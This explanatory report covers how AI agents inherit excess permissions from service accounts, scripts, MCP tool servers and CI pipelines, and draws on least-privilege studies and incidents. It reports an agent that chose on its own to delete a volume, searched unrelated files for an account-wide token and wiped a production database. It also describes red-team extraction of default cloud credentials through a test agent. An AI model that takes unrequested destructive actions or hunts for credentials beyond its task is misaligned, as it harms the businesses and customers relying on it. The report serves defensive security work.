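# AI agents and the permissions of legacy scripts and service accounts

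## Why scripts and service accounts hold more permission than they use

Companies rely on unattended programs for much of the routine running of their computer systems, such as copying databases at night, testing new code, sending invoices and clearing out old files. Each program needs permission to use the systems it works on, and an administrator often grants that permission when the program goes into service and never reviews it. Companies now let AI agents work through these programs' accounts. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. This raises the question of how much damage an agent can do by mistake with permissions that somebody chose for a fixed program.

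### A cleanup job and its account

For example, an online shop keeps a table of login sessions in its database. Each customer login adds a row, which is useless after a day. At two each morning, cron, the scheduler on Unix-like systems, runs a short script that deletes the expired rows. Engineers call a program scheduled this way a cron job. The script logs in to the database through a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person and has its own permissions. It logs in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets anyone who holds it use the account's permissions. Here the credential is a password in a configuration file next to the script.

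The script reaches the server through a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and often deploys software when its code changes. The pipeline has a service account too, and it keeps a second copy of the database password so it can test the cleanup script before releasing it.

The cleanup job only needs to read and delete rows in one table, but its account can also drop any table in the database, which removes the table and everything in it, including orders and customer records. Nobody decided that a cleanup job should be able to do this. The engineer who wrote it six years ago gave the account the database owner's role because that role was available and the job worked. The right to drop tables is a standing permission, which means the account always holds it, whether or not its current task needs it.

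This account breaks the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The first benefit they gave was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

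### How the excess builds up

When a service account has too little permission for a nightly job, the job fails and an engineer finds the error message in the morning. Excess permission causes no such error. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that, in protection mechanisms generally, a mistaken refusal comes to light quickly, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed in normal use. Corrections therefore tend to add permission rather than remove it.

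Jobs that share an account hold even more permission than they use. Suppose the shop's sales report and its monthly import, which rebuilds a table from scratch, both log in with the cleanup account's password because that account already existed. The account now needs every permission that any of the three jobs uses, so each job also gets the permissions of the other two. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) found this pattern to be the norm on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small functions on demand. Of the 789 open-source applications analysed, 699 had a single policy covering all their functions, and only 52 used separate policies for individual functions. One application, a task-management service, has five functions that work on one database table. Each function needs exactly one of the six operations that the shared policy allows, so the function that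 lists tasks can also delete them.

Choosing the right permissions is also tedious. Cloud platforms offer hundreds of services, each with many actions, and the documentation on which permission each call in the code requires is scattered and often incomplete. Developers in a hurry write a wildcard instead, which for Amazon's storage service S3 covers all 106 actions. Access tokens can be just as broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older type of token. The token gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach, although summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools.

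Permissions can grow even when nobody at the company changes them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, Amazon mistakenly added the right to read stored objects to a ready-made policy that it had meant to cover only metadata.

No one is responsible for removing permissions once they are granted. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* contrasts software with employees. Company records show when an employee starts and leaves, but a software account has no such end date and can gradually fall out of use. Developers also hard-code these accounts, which makes them difficult to remove without side effects. The essay *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* says that service accounts were easy to create and that no one was responsible for deleting them. In the shop, the engineer who chose the owner's role has left. Her successor could reduce the account's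 permissions, but the import might then fail at the end of the month, and everyone would know who had caused it.

Organisations had sensible reasons for granting some of the excess permission. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that firms settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) from Oso, a company that sells access-control software, describes organisations that deliberately grant workers broad access to avoid delaying their work. The excess did little harm as long as most of the permission went unused.

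### How much of it goes unused

An often cited figure is that cloud identities, meaning the accounts of both people and software, use only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues repeat it but caution that it comes from one vendor's analysis. They cite a Microsoft blog post of 30 March 2023, which leads to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 risk assessments. For software alone (virtual machines, apps, services, containers and scripts), the report gives a less precise figure of under 5%. It also classes over 80% of these identities as inactive, meaning that they had used none of their permissions in 90 days. "Under 5%" is therefore the more suitable figure for the cleanup account. The report hardly describes its method, and it ends with an invitation to try Microsoft's own permissions-management product.

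The 1% figure is one of a series. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) assessed more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 2024 report, with data for 2023, found that identities overall used 2% of their permissions and software identities used 3%. The change from 1% to 2% is weak evidence of improvement, since the 2024 figures come from customers of the product. The 2024 report is also slightly inconsistent in its counts. It states that software identities outnumber human ones ten to one, but its own totals, 174.3 million and 34.5 million, give a ratio of about five to one.

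Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports on a study that the data-security company conducted with Oso, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. The study mainly concerns people who use business applications, so it provides little evidence about service accounts. Oso describes the remaining 4% as the share of their access that workers use, whereas Cyera says that in most applications only 4% of workers do anything at all, and that those workers use 17% of their permissions. If Cyera's two numbers hold and permissions are spread evenly among workers, the share in use is closer to 0.7%.

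The Lambda study is the better evidence for software. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analyzed the applications' code instead of observing them run. Their tool, PrivLess, lists the calls each function makes to Amazon's services, looks up the permission each call requires, and compares the result with what the developer granted. Across the 789 applications, developers had granted 538,390 permissions where the code needed 1,896, so 99.65% were surplus. Wildcards account for most of the surplus and raise the average to 683.37 permissions granted per application, against 2.40 needed. The medians, 9 granted and 1 needed, describe an ordinary application better. By PrivLess's count, 47.7% of the applications held more permissions than they needed, and 41.3% held permissions that could destroy data, whether or not they needed them. The sample consists of public projects with at least ten stars on GitHub,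 so private company systems could be better or worse.

The sources agree that scripts and service accounts hold more permission than they use, and build workflows show the same excess. The sources agree on little else, partly because they count different things. Oso, for example, counts a permission as fully used when a worker who may read 500 records opens one of them. A single percentage for "unused permission" is therefore not very informative, but it seems safe to say that service accounts commonly hold several times the permission their jobs require.

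### What changes when an agent holds the credential

A fixed script is limited by both its permissions and its code. The permissions determine which commands the database will accept, and the code determines which commands the script will send. The cleanup job can therefore only delete rows from the sessions table. It hasn't used its permission to drop tables in six years because the script doesn't contain that command. An engineer can confirm this by reading the script. PrivLess automates that reading, and its measurements are meaningful only because the code doesn't change.

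An agent lacks the second limit. With an ordinary app, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain, an analyst can examine the code and work out why it needs each permission. With an agent there is only a task in everyday language, which may change from one request to the next. There is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect writes many programs as it goes. (Its developers can of course restrict the tools it may call, but that is a permission by another name.)

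Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why logins have become slow, and the agent uses the cleanup account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that some organisations run agents on shared or generic service accounts. The agent finds a bloated sessions table. It might delete the expired rows, as the script does, or drop the table and create a new one, which is faster but logs every customer out. It might also drop a table with a similar name that holds paid subscriptions. The database would accept any of these commands from that account, with no attacker involved.

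The agent can do more than its account's own list of permissions shows. Parkinson and colleagues use the term effective authority for the full set of operations, each on a particular resource, that an agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Scripts can add to that set too. If the agent has a weak account but can edit the cleanup script, whatever it writes there will run at two in the morning with the owner's role. If it can read the pipeline's settings, it has the password. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem with a user called O'Hara and a file X. Finding out whether O'Hara could ever open the file requires checking whether he has access now, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

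Blast radius is the most damage that one mistake can do with a given effective authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) measures it up to the point where the system would require a new authorization decision, and argues that it is set by authority rather than instructions. A line in the agent's prompt that forbids dropping tables may make the agent less likely to drop them, but its password still allows it to.

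The points above concern what an agent could do. Cyera goes further, arguing that human habit limited which permissions were used and that agents will remove that limit. It offers usage data for the first claim but none for the second.

### A mistake that automation enlarged in 2022

Some fixed scripts are less constrained than the cleanup job. A script that takes its targets from a list acts on whatever the list contains, so a human error in the list can do a great deal of harm with no agent involved. Atlassian (2022), which makes the work-tracking software Jira, published an unusually detailed review of such a case.

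The company had built the functions of a separate app, Insight, into one of its main products and wanted to use an existing script to delete the old app from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of the IDs of the app installations. The API behind the script accepted either kind and deleted whatever the ID referred to, without a confirmation step.

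Several checks missed the error. Peer reviewers looked at which interface the script called and how, but did not check what the identifiers referred to. The trial in a test environment could not have caught the error because the identifiers did not exist there. The first live run, on 30 sites, went well because its list dated from before the mix-up.

On 5 April 2022 the script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. When the first customer complained at 07:46, about 300 sites had already been deleted, assuming an even pace. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and the engineers did not connect the complaint with the script until 08:53.

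The backups were sound, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But Atlassian could easily restore only single sites. It had no way to restore hundreds of sites at once, each spread across many linked products, and the last customers waited until 18 April.

Atlassian blames the event on a communication gap and a missing warning and does not describe it as a permissions failure, which seems too narrow. If the credential had only allowed deleting apps, the first site identifier would have produced an error. The company's remedies also suggest that permissions were part of the problem. It committed to soft deletes, which staff can undo for a set period, and in November 2022 it reported that it had reduced the number of services able to carry out deletions. Still, someone who favours better judgement over narrower permissions can also cite the case, since a correct list would have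 prevented the event.

### The claim, its rival and a simple sum

The damage from an agent's mistake may depend more on the permissions within the agent's reach than on the mistake itself. *Your AI Agent Is a Service Account That Can Improvise* puts it this way: "The credential decides the blast radius." Jarmak argues for this claim from incident reports and the accounts of individual organisations, but acknowledges that this evidence includes no controlled comparison of the containment practices the book recommends.

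There are good reasons for the rival view that the agent's own choices are the main cause. The right to drop tables harmed nobody in six years, and it won't until some program sends the command. Parkinson and colleagues also cite tests over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an overly powerful tool more than 30% of the time, although a weaker one would have been enough. If the rival view is right, a company should spend money on better agents before it reviews old accounts.

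If permissions determine how much damage an agent does, the same blundering agent should do far more damage on a broad account than on a narrow one. If the agent's choices determine it, the large difference should be between a careful agent and a careless one on the same broad account.

A simple sum helps to keep the parts of the problem separate. It is this report's own device and comes from no published model. For every harmful effect within the agent's reach, multiply four factors, then add up the results:

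**Expected loss = total over all harmful effects of: attempts × (1 − share stopped) × (1 − share recovered) × loss**

Attempts are the number of times per month that the agent tries to take the harmful action. The share stopped is the fraction of attempts that a permission check, an approval or another barrier blocks. The share recovered is the fraction of the remaining loss that backups or an undo function recover. The loss is the damage from one occurrence if nothing is recovered.

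All the numbers in the term for dropping the wrong table are assumed. The agent carries out 200 tasks a month and tries to drop a wrong table in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, an average of 0.2 attempts a month. Each drop costs $100,000.

| Assumed controls | Calculation | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × $100,000 | $20,000 |
| A barrier stops 90% of attempts | $20,000 × 0.10 | $2,000 |
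| The same barrier, and backups recover 95% of the rest | $2,000 × 0.05 | $100 |

An agent that errs a tenth as often cuts the $20,000 to $2,000, exactly as the barrier does, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer either view. But if the shop takes away the right to drop tables and leaves the agent no other way to do it, 100% of attempts are stopped, for every table and whatever the agent's reason. The risk of deleting the wrong rows from the sessions table remains, because the job has to be able to delete rows there.

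The monthly average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses occur. With an attempt every five months and no controls, the shop loses nothing for months and then $100,000 in a day. Blast radius is about the size of that one-day loss, which matters more than the average to a business too small to survive it.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation wrongly treats its factors as independent. Jarmak relates a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a live database in nine seconds. The backups couldn't be recovered either, because the same credentials reached both. The account is self-reported, but any company can easily check whether its own credentials overlap in this way. If the cleanup credential also opens the shop's backup store, the incident that makes recovery necessary can also reduce the share recovered from 95% to zero, which returns the $100 figure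 to $2,000. If the credential can rewrite the access rules as well, the barrier may also fail, and the figure returns to $20,000. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys and giving them to different holders, so that no single accident is enough to defeat the protection.

Overly narrow permissions can also increase the number of unwanted actions an agent attempts. Jarmak cites one organisation's summary of a year of running agents internally, in which such permissions left the agents with an incomplete view of the systems they worked on. An agent that cannot see which tables the shop still uses may be more likely to drop the wrong one.

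## How an agent comes to act with an existing account's permissions

In the shop example, the agent that looked into the slow logins used the cleanup job's account. An agent can end up using permissions that somebody set up for another purpose in at least six ways. These differ in what the agent receives, whose identity is on its requests, and where a company could set a limit.

| Route | What the agent receives | Identity on the request | Where a limit could go |
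|---|---|---|---|
| It runs in a developer's session | The logins stored on that machine | The developer | Separate, short-lived credentials for the agent |
| It is part of an application | The application's service account | The application | An account for the agent alone |
| It runs on a cloud platform | The platform's default account | An account the platform manages | The choice of account at deployment |
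| It finds a credential in a file | Whatever that credential permits | The credential's owner | The credential's scope, and which files the agent can read |
| It calls an old script or a tool server | The effects of the program's permissions, without the credential | The script's or server's account | The inputs the program accepts, and its account |
| A user delegates access | A token with listed permissions | The user, sometimes with the agent named too | The listed permissions and the token's lifetime |

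One agent can have several of these at once, and its effective authority covers all of them.

### A developer's own logins

A coding agent often runs in a developer's terminal or code editor, where it can usually read whatever the developer can. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials agents typically pick up there, all of which work from any machine: a key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, a saved login for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing software packages.

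An agent gets this access from where it runs, without anyone having to decide to grant it. If one of the shop's engineers can deploy the website and restore the database, so can an agent that the engineer has asked to fix a spelling mistake. The services they connect to can't distinguish the agent from the engineer. The shop presumably gave the engineer wide access because it trusted the engineer to know when not to use it, but nobody made that judgement about the agent.

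*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving the agent's permissions from the developer's task, so that a request to fix a failing test would not also give the agent write access to the pipeline. A separate service would issue a short-lived credential for each operation, and the agent would hold no lasting secrets. Ganesan's design keeps the keys in secure hardware outside the agent's reach. A person signs a mandate listing the allowed services and actions and an expiry date, and approves risky actions one at a time, on a phone if necessary. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and developers who write wildcards into cloud policies might well sign broad mandates too.

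### An application's service account

Suppose the shop adds an assistant to its customer-service software. The software already has a service account that can read and change orders, and the quickest way to connect the assistant is to send its requests through that account. The assistant's requests then reach the database as requests from the customer-service software, like those it received before.

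*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this "imports the worst properties of service accounts" and adds that an agent can delegate work to other agents.

According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, can use a fixed API key. An administrator creates a long-lived token in the system that Copilot will consult, typically under a user's account or a service account, and uploads it to Microsoft. Copilot then sends the token with every request to that system, so it uses the permissions of the account the administrator picked, no matter who asks the question.

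The usual proposal is to give the agent its own identity. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes keeping this identity separate from those of the user, the service, the model and any parent agent. If the agent starts a helper, the helper would get only the tools and data for its part of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends SPIFFE, a standard under which a program proves what it is and receives an identity document that is valid for minutes.

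With a separate account, the shop can remove a permission from the assistant without breaking the rest of the software. But if an administrator copies the old role onto the new account, only the name in the logs changes, and the assistant can do as much damage as before.

### A cloud platform's default account

Cloud platforms that host agents also need to supply an account for them, and customers who don't choose one get the default. *Double Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, examined the default on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. Unit 42 published the finding on 31 March 2026, judging by the date of The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026).

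An agent deployed on Vertex AI's Agent Engine ran by default with what Google calls a service agent, a service account that Google manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. Unit 42 deployed a test agent, obtained this account's credentials through it, and found that the credentials gave read access to all the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google describes the account as "per-project, per-product", which suggests that all agents using the default account in one project share an identity.

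The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own restricted software images. Their scopes, which set which Google services a token can be used for, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. But a request to those services also needs a matching permission, which Google did not grant by default. Unit 42 considers this an effective boundary, though it objects to broad scopes that customers cannot edit.

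Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also recommended that customers use their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs, and confirmed that other controls prevent the default account from altering Google's production images. Google has since changed the deployment process that Unit 42 used. Two months earlier, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) had described default settings in two parts of Vertex AI that let users with few permissions act as a more powerful service agent.

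Unit 42 studied a malicious agent, so its work does not measure how often an ordinary agent would go beyond its task. The storage permissions it singles out allow reading and listing, so a mistake with them could expose data but not delete it. An agent with a general tool for reading storage might, for example, put figures from the payroll bucket into a sales summary. Google's remedy would prevent this, but only for customers who replace the default.

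### A credential in a file: the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's live database. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A few days later, Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Later retellings disagree about the date and the kind of key involved, but Crane's wording puts the deletion on the afternoon of Friday 24 April.

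The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. To do that it needed a token for Railway's API, through which programs send the company commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

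Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He says he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and that nothing warned him of this when he created it. The agent sent a single command with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

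The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

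Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data back within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Most of the disruption was therefore waiting for the right person at Railway to look. The nine-second deletion that Jarmak describes appears to be the same event, in which case the backups survived after all.

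The two accounts agree on the main events. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume. He writes that the API honoured the request "the same way it would for a CLI command or a CI pipeline" (a CLI is a tool for typing commands). Deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated command at once. When people deleted something through Railway's dashboard, the deletion was held for 48 hours so it could be undone. The older API route that the agent called deleted data immediately until Railway added the same 48-hour delay that week.

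Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and a customer can narrow a project token to a single environment. The token in this case covered the whole account, the widest setting. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

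Railway's narrower tokens might not have saved the database. As Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works but not what it can do there. He mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway offers to outside applications. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in the live environment, where it could presumably also delete the live volume. Crane overstates his case when he says that tokens have no limits by environment, but he seems to be right that they have no limits by operation.

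### The token and the search for it

The token's permissions determined how much the agent could destroy. If they had covered only domains, as Crane believed they did, the same command would have produced an error and PocketOS would have lost nothing, however poor the agent's judgement.

Yet the token had done no harm until an agent went looking for it. A fixed script that met the same credential mismatch would most likely have stopped with an error, because nobody writes a script to search unrelated files for a stronger key. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but according to both detailed accounts, nobody gave it the token. The agent chose to delete something without being asked, then looked for a credential that would let it. If it had asked Crane about the mismatch instead, the excess permission would have stayed harmless, like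 the shop's unused right to drop tables.

The agent chose to attempt the action, and the token's permissions allowed it to succeed, so the case partly supports both views. A single incident described by two interested parties can't settle how often each kind of failure occurs. The case does count against one version of the permissions view, in which a company looks only at the account it assigned to the agent. A review of the agent's access to staging would have missed the danger, because the damaging permission came with a different credential.

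Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. When he asked the agent to explain, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reason is plausible, but a language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action. The main rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the version-control program, so its wording arguably did not cover deleting a volume.

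A company can try to keep such files away from the agent, but blocking one tool may leave another open. *AuthorityLens* (2026) audited the permissions of OpenCode, a coding agent. In its standard "build" mode, the agent needs approval to use its file-reading tool on a .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. But the same mode lets it run shell commands without approval, including ordinary ones that print a file's contents. The "plan" mode has a similar gap because it forbids ordinary edits but allows shell commands. Unless something outside the agent limits the shell, these restrictions mainly work when the agent uses the expected tool.

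Keeping such secrets off the machine is safer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes requests for the agent. One of them, MiniScope, handles an agent's requests during a session without showing the agent a reusable credential. The agent has no reusable credential to find, but it can still ask the intermediary to do something harmful.

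### Scripts and tool servers with permissions of their own

An agent doesn't need to hold a credential if it can call a program that holds one. Programmers knew about this problem long before AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX with statistics about how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory.

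The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write there. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. It needed the licence for the statistics and should have used only the user's authority for the debugging output. A program in this position is a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company later added the licence.

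Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose an engineer changed the cleanup script to take a table name so that colleagues could reuse it. An agent that has no database password but is allowed to run the script mistakenly passes it "subscriptions" instead of "sessions". The script then deletes every subscription more than a day old. The database receives the command from the cleanup account, which has the owner's role, and the database has no information about the agent.

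Hardy rejected the idea of having the compiler check file names because the billing file was not the only sensitive one, new files would keep appearing, and users had good reasons to send output to other directories. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it. The shop's case is easier than Hardy's because the script has no good reason to touch most tables. A short list of permitted tables inside the script would be enough, provided the agent cannot edit the script.

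### How tool servers store their credentials

Many agents now connect to external services through tool servers, programs that offer actions such as "list issues" or "run query". Most of the evidence concerns servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool server often holds a credential for the service it connects to, so it can become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

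The most quoted figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. The study found that 88% of open-source MCP servers require credentials. About 53% rely on long-lived static keys or access tokens, which owners rarely replace. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts.

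These figures are rough. The study covered 5,205 code repositories, which others cite as the number of servers, but about 30% did not contain a real server, leaving around 3,600. A language model classified the servers from their README files (the introductory notes for users), not their code, and could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of them. Astrix also released a free tool for the problem alongside the study and sells a larger product. Still, among the servers the model could classify, static credentials outnumber OAuth by about six to one, and only severe misclassification would reverse that.

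The security firm Trail of Bits had seen the same habit a few months earlier. Its *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that most MCP servers take credentials from the command line or from environment variables, often through an AI application's configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database do this. An agent that can read that file can take the key and, without going through the server, send commands that the server's tools don't offer, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the routes that Railway had designed for agents.

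Newer studies examine how agents connect to the server. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a static token or key. The OAuth figure is higher than in the Astrix study, but this doesn't show that practice has improved, because the two studies measured different things. Skverer examined which credential a server needs for the service behind it, mainly in code that people download and run themselves. Zhou and colleagues examined what a caller must present to a server that is already online.

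A server that doesn't authenticate its callers may still have broad access itself. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. In a wider pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. An agent that can call such a tool has whatever permissions the server's account has on that machine.

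A company can limit the account behind the server, for instance by giving it a read-only credential. It can also limit which requests the server accepts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions the ETDI proposal, in which a tool's provider signs a versioned definition that lists the permissions the tool needs. An administrator could then at least compare that list with the permissions of the server's credential.

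### Access that a user delegates

In the remaining route, somebody decides before the agent starts what it may do. With OAuth, a user logs in to a service, then reviews and approves a list of requested permissions, and the agent receives a token limited to those permissions. The shop's manager could let an agent read only the sales reports.

The request can also name both the agent and the person it acts for. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that records the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. The service can then distinguish an agent acting for the manager from the manager, which it cannot do when the agent uses the manager's password. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the token can record that step too.

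*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes what the standard mechanisms leave open. When they issue a token, they check whether a program may act for a user on a resource. They can record a chain of agents, but they do not automatically reduce the permissions at each step, so a helper agent with a small task may receive all of the first agent's permissions. They also do not account for what the agent has already done. For example, an agent may have good reason both to read customer records and to post on a public support page, and cause harm only if it posts those records there.

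Some newer designs address these gaps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes AIP, which ties delegated authority to specific calls, and CAPMAS, whose tokens can lose but not gain permissions as agents pass them on. The system in *Bounded Agents* keeps a session history and a budget, and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

OAuth also depends on careful implementation. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over an account. In 81 of the 119 cases, the server was also using delegated access to another service, so the user's approval had to carry correctly across two systems.

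Railway offers a route of this kind through its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. A delegated token also limits only the requests an agent makes with it. If the PocketOS agent had held a token for one staging project, the account-wide token would still have been in the file.

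## Agents inside build pipelines and scheduled jobs

A single run of a build pipeline may use a token for the code repository, stored passwords for other systems and an account that can change the live site. Some teams now run agents inside their pipelines to sort bug reports, review code or repair failing tests. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes agents that also edit the pipelines and deploy software, while a person approves only the finished result.

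### One run, from trigger to deployment

Suppose the shop keeps its code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, its pipeline service. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the events that start a run and the work to do. An engineer changes the cleanup script and pushes the change to the repository, which starts a run. A workflow can also start at a set time, or when someone opens a bug report (an issue) or proposes a change (a pull request). *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that a push could start 62.5% of the workflows collected for the study, a pull request 32.8% and a timer 15.8%.

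GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine, called a runner, for each job in the workflow. A job is a series of steps. The first usually copies the repository onto the runner. Later steps run commands, scripts from the repository, or components that other developers have published. In the shop's run, one step builds the software and the next tests the cleanup script.

The runner also receives a token for the repository, which stops working when the job ends. The token covers 16 kinds of content, including code, deployments and issues (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025). Developers can set access to most of these to read, write or none for a workflow or a job, but not for a single step. An example in *Granite* is a job that checks documentation, in which one step lists the changed files and another comments on the pull request. Only the commenting step needs write access to pull requests, but the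 listing step has it too and could use it to approve one. In March 2025 an attacker took over the component used in the listing step and made it print credentials from the runner's memory into the logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

The workflow may also use stored secrets, which are passwords and keys that an administrator has saved in GitHub's settings, including the shop's database password. Koishybayev and colleagues found that the runner decrypted every secret named in a workflow into one file that every step could read. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) still describes everything in a run as sharing one trust domain by default, with credentials accessible to every process on the machine.

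Finally, the pipeline logs in to the shop's server with a deploy account and replaces the old script with the new one.

| Point in the run | What an agent there could read | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The code, issues and pull requests open to it | Which runs start, and on what code |
| The runner | Every file on the machine that its user can open | Files that later steps use |
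| The job's token | Whatever the token can read on GitHub | Code, issues or releases, if the token can write |
| The stored secrets | The passwords and keys themselves | Whatever they open elsewhere, such as the shop's database |
| The deploy account | Files and settings on the live server | The live site and its scheduled scripts |

An agent that can run shell commands on the runner often has several of the kinds of access listed in this table. *GitInject* (2026) lists what agents in pipelines inherit from the workflow: a repository token, the ability to post comments, a shell on the runner and, in some configurations, the ability to start further workflows.

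### Permission to edit code

An agent outside the pipeline might have no password or deploy account, only permission to push changes to the shop's repository. The pipeline runs the build and test scripts in that repository, so the agent can choose the runner's commands by editing those scripts. If the workflow deploys every change to the main branch, the agent's edit reaches the live server minutes later, which means write access to the repository is enough to deploy.

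Requiring a review before merging would interrupt this route, but the pipeline may run the new code before the review. Koishybayev and colleagues report that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that outsiders send from their own copies of a repository, but shares them with pull requests from within the project. The shop's agent works within the project, so its pull requests would get the secrets. Suppose it repairs a failing test for the cleanup script by pointing the test at a different table. The pipeline runs the test with the stored password, which opens the live database, and the script deletes the rows before a reviewer has looked at the change.

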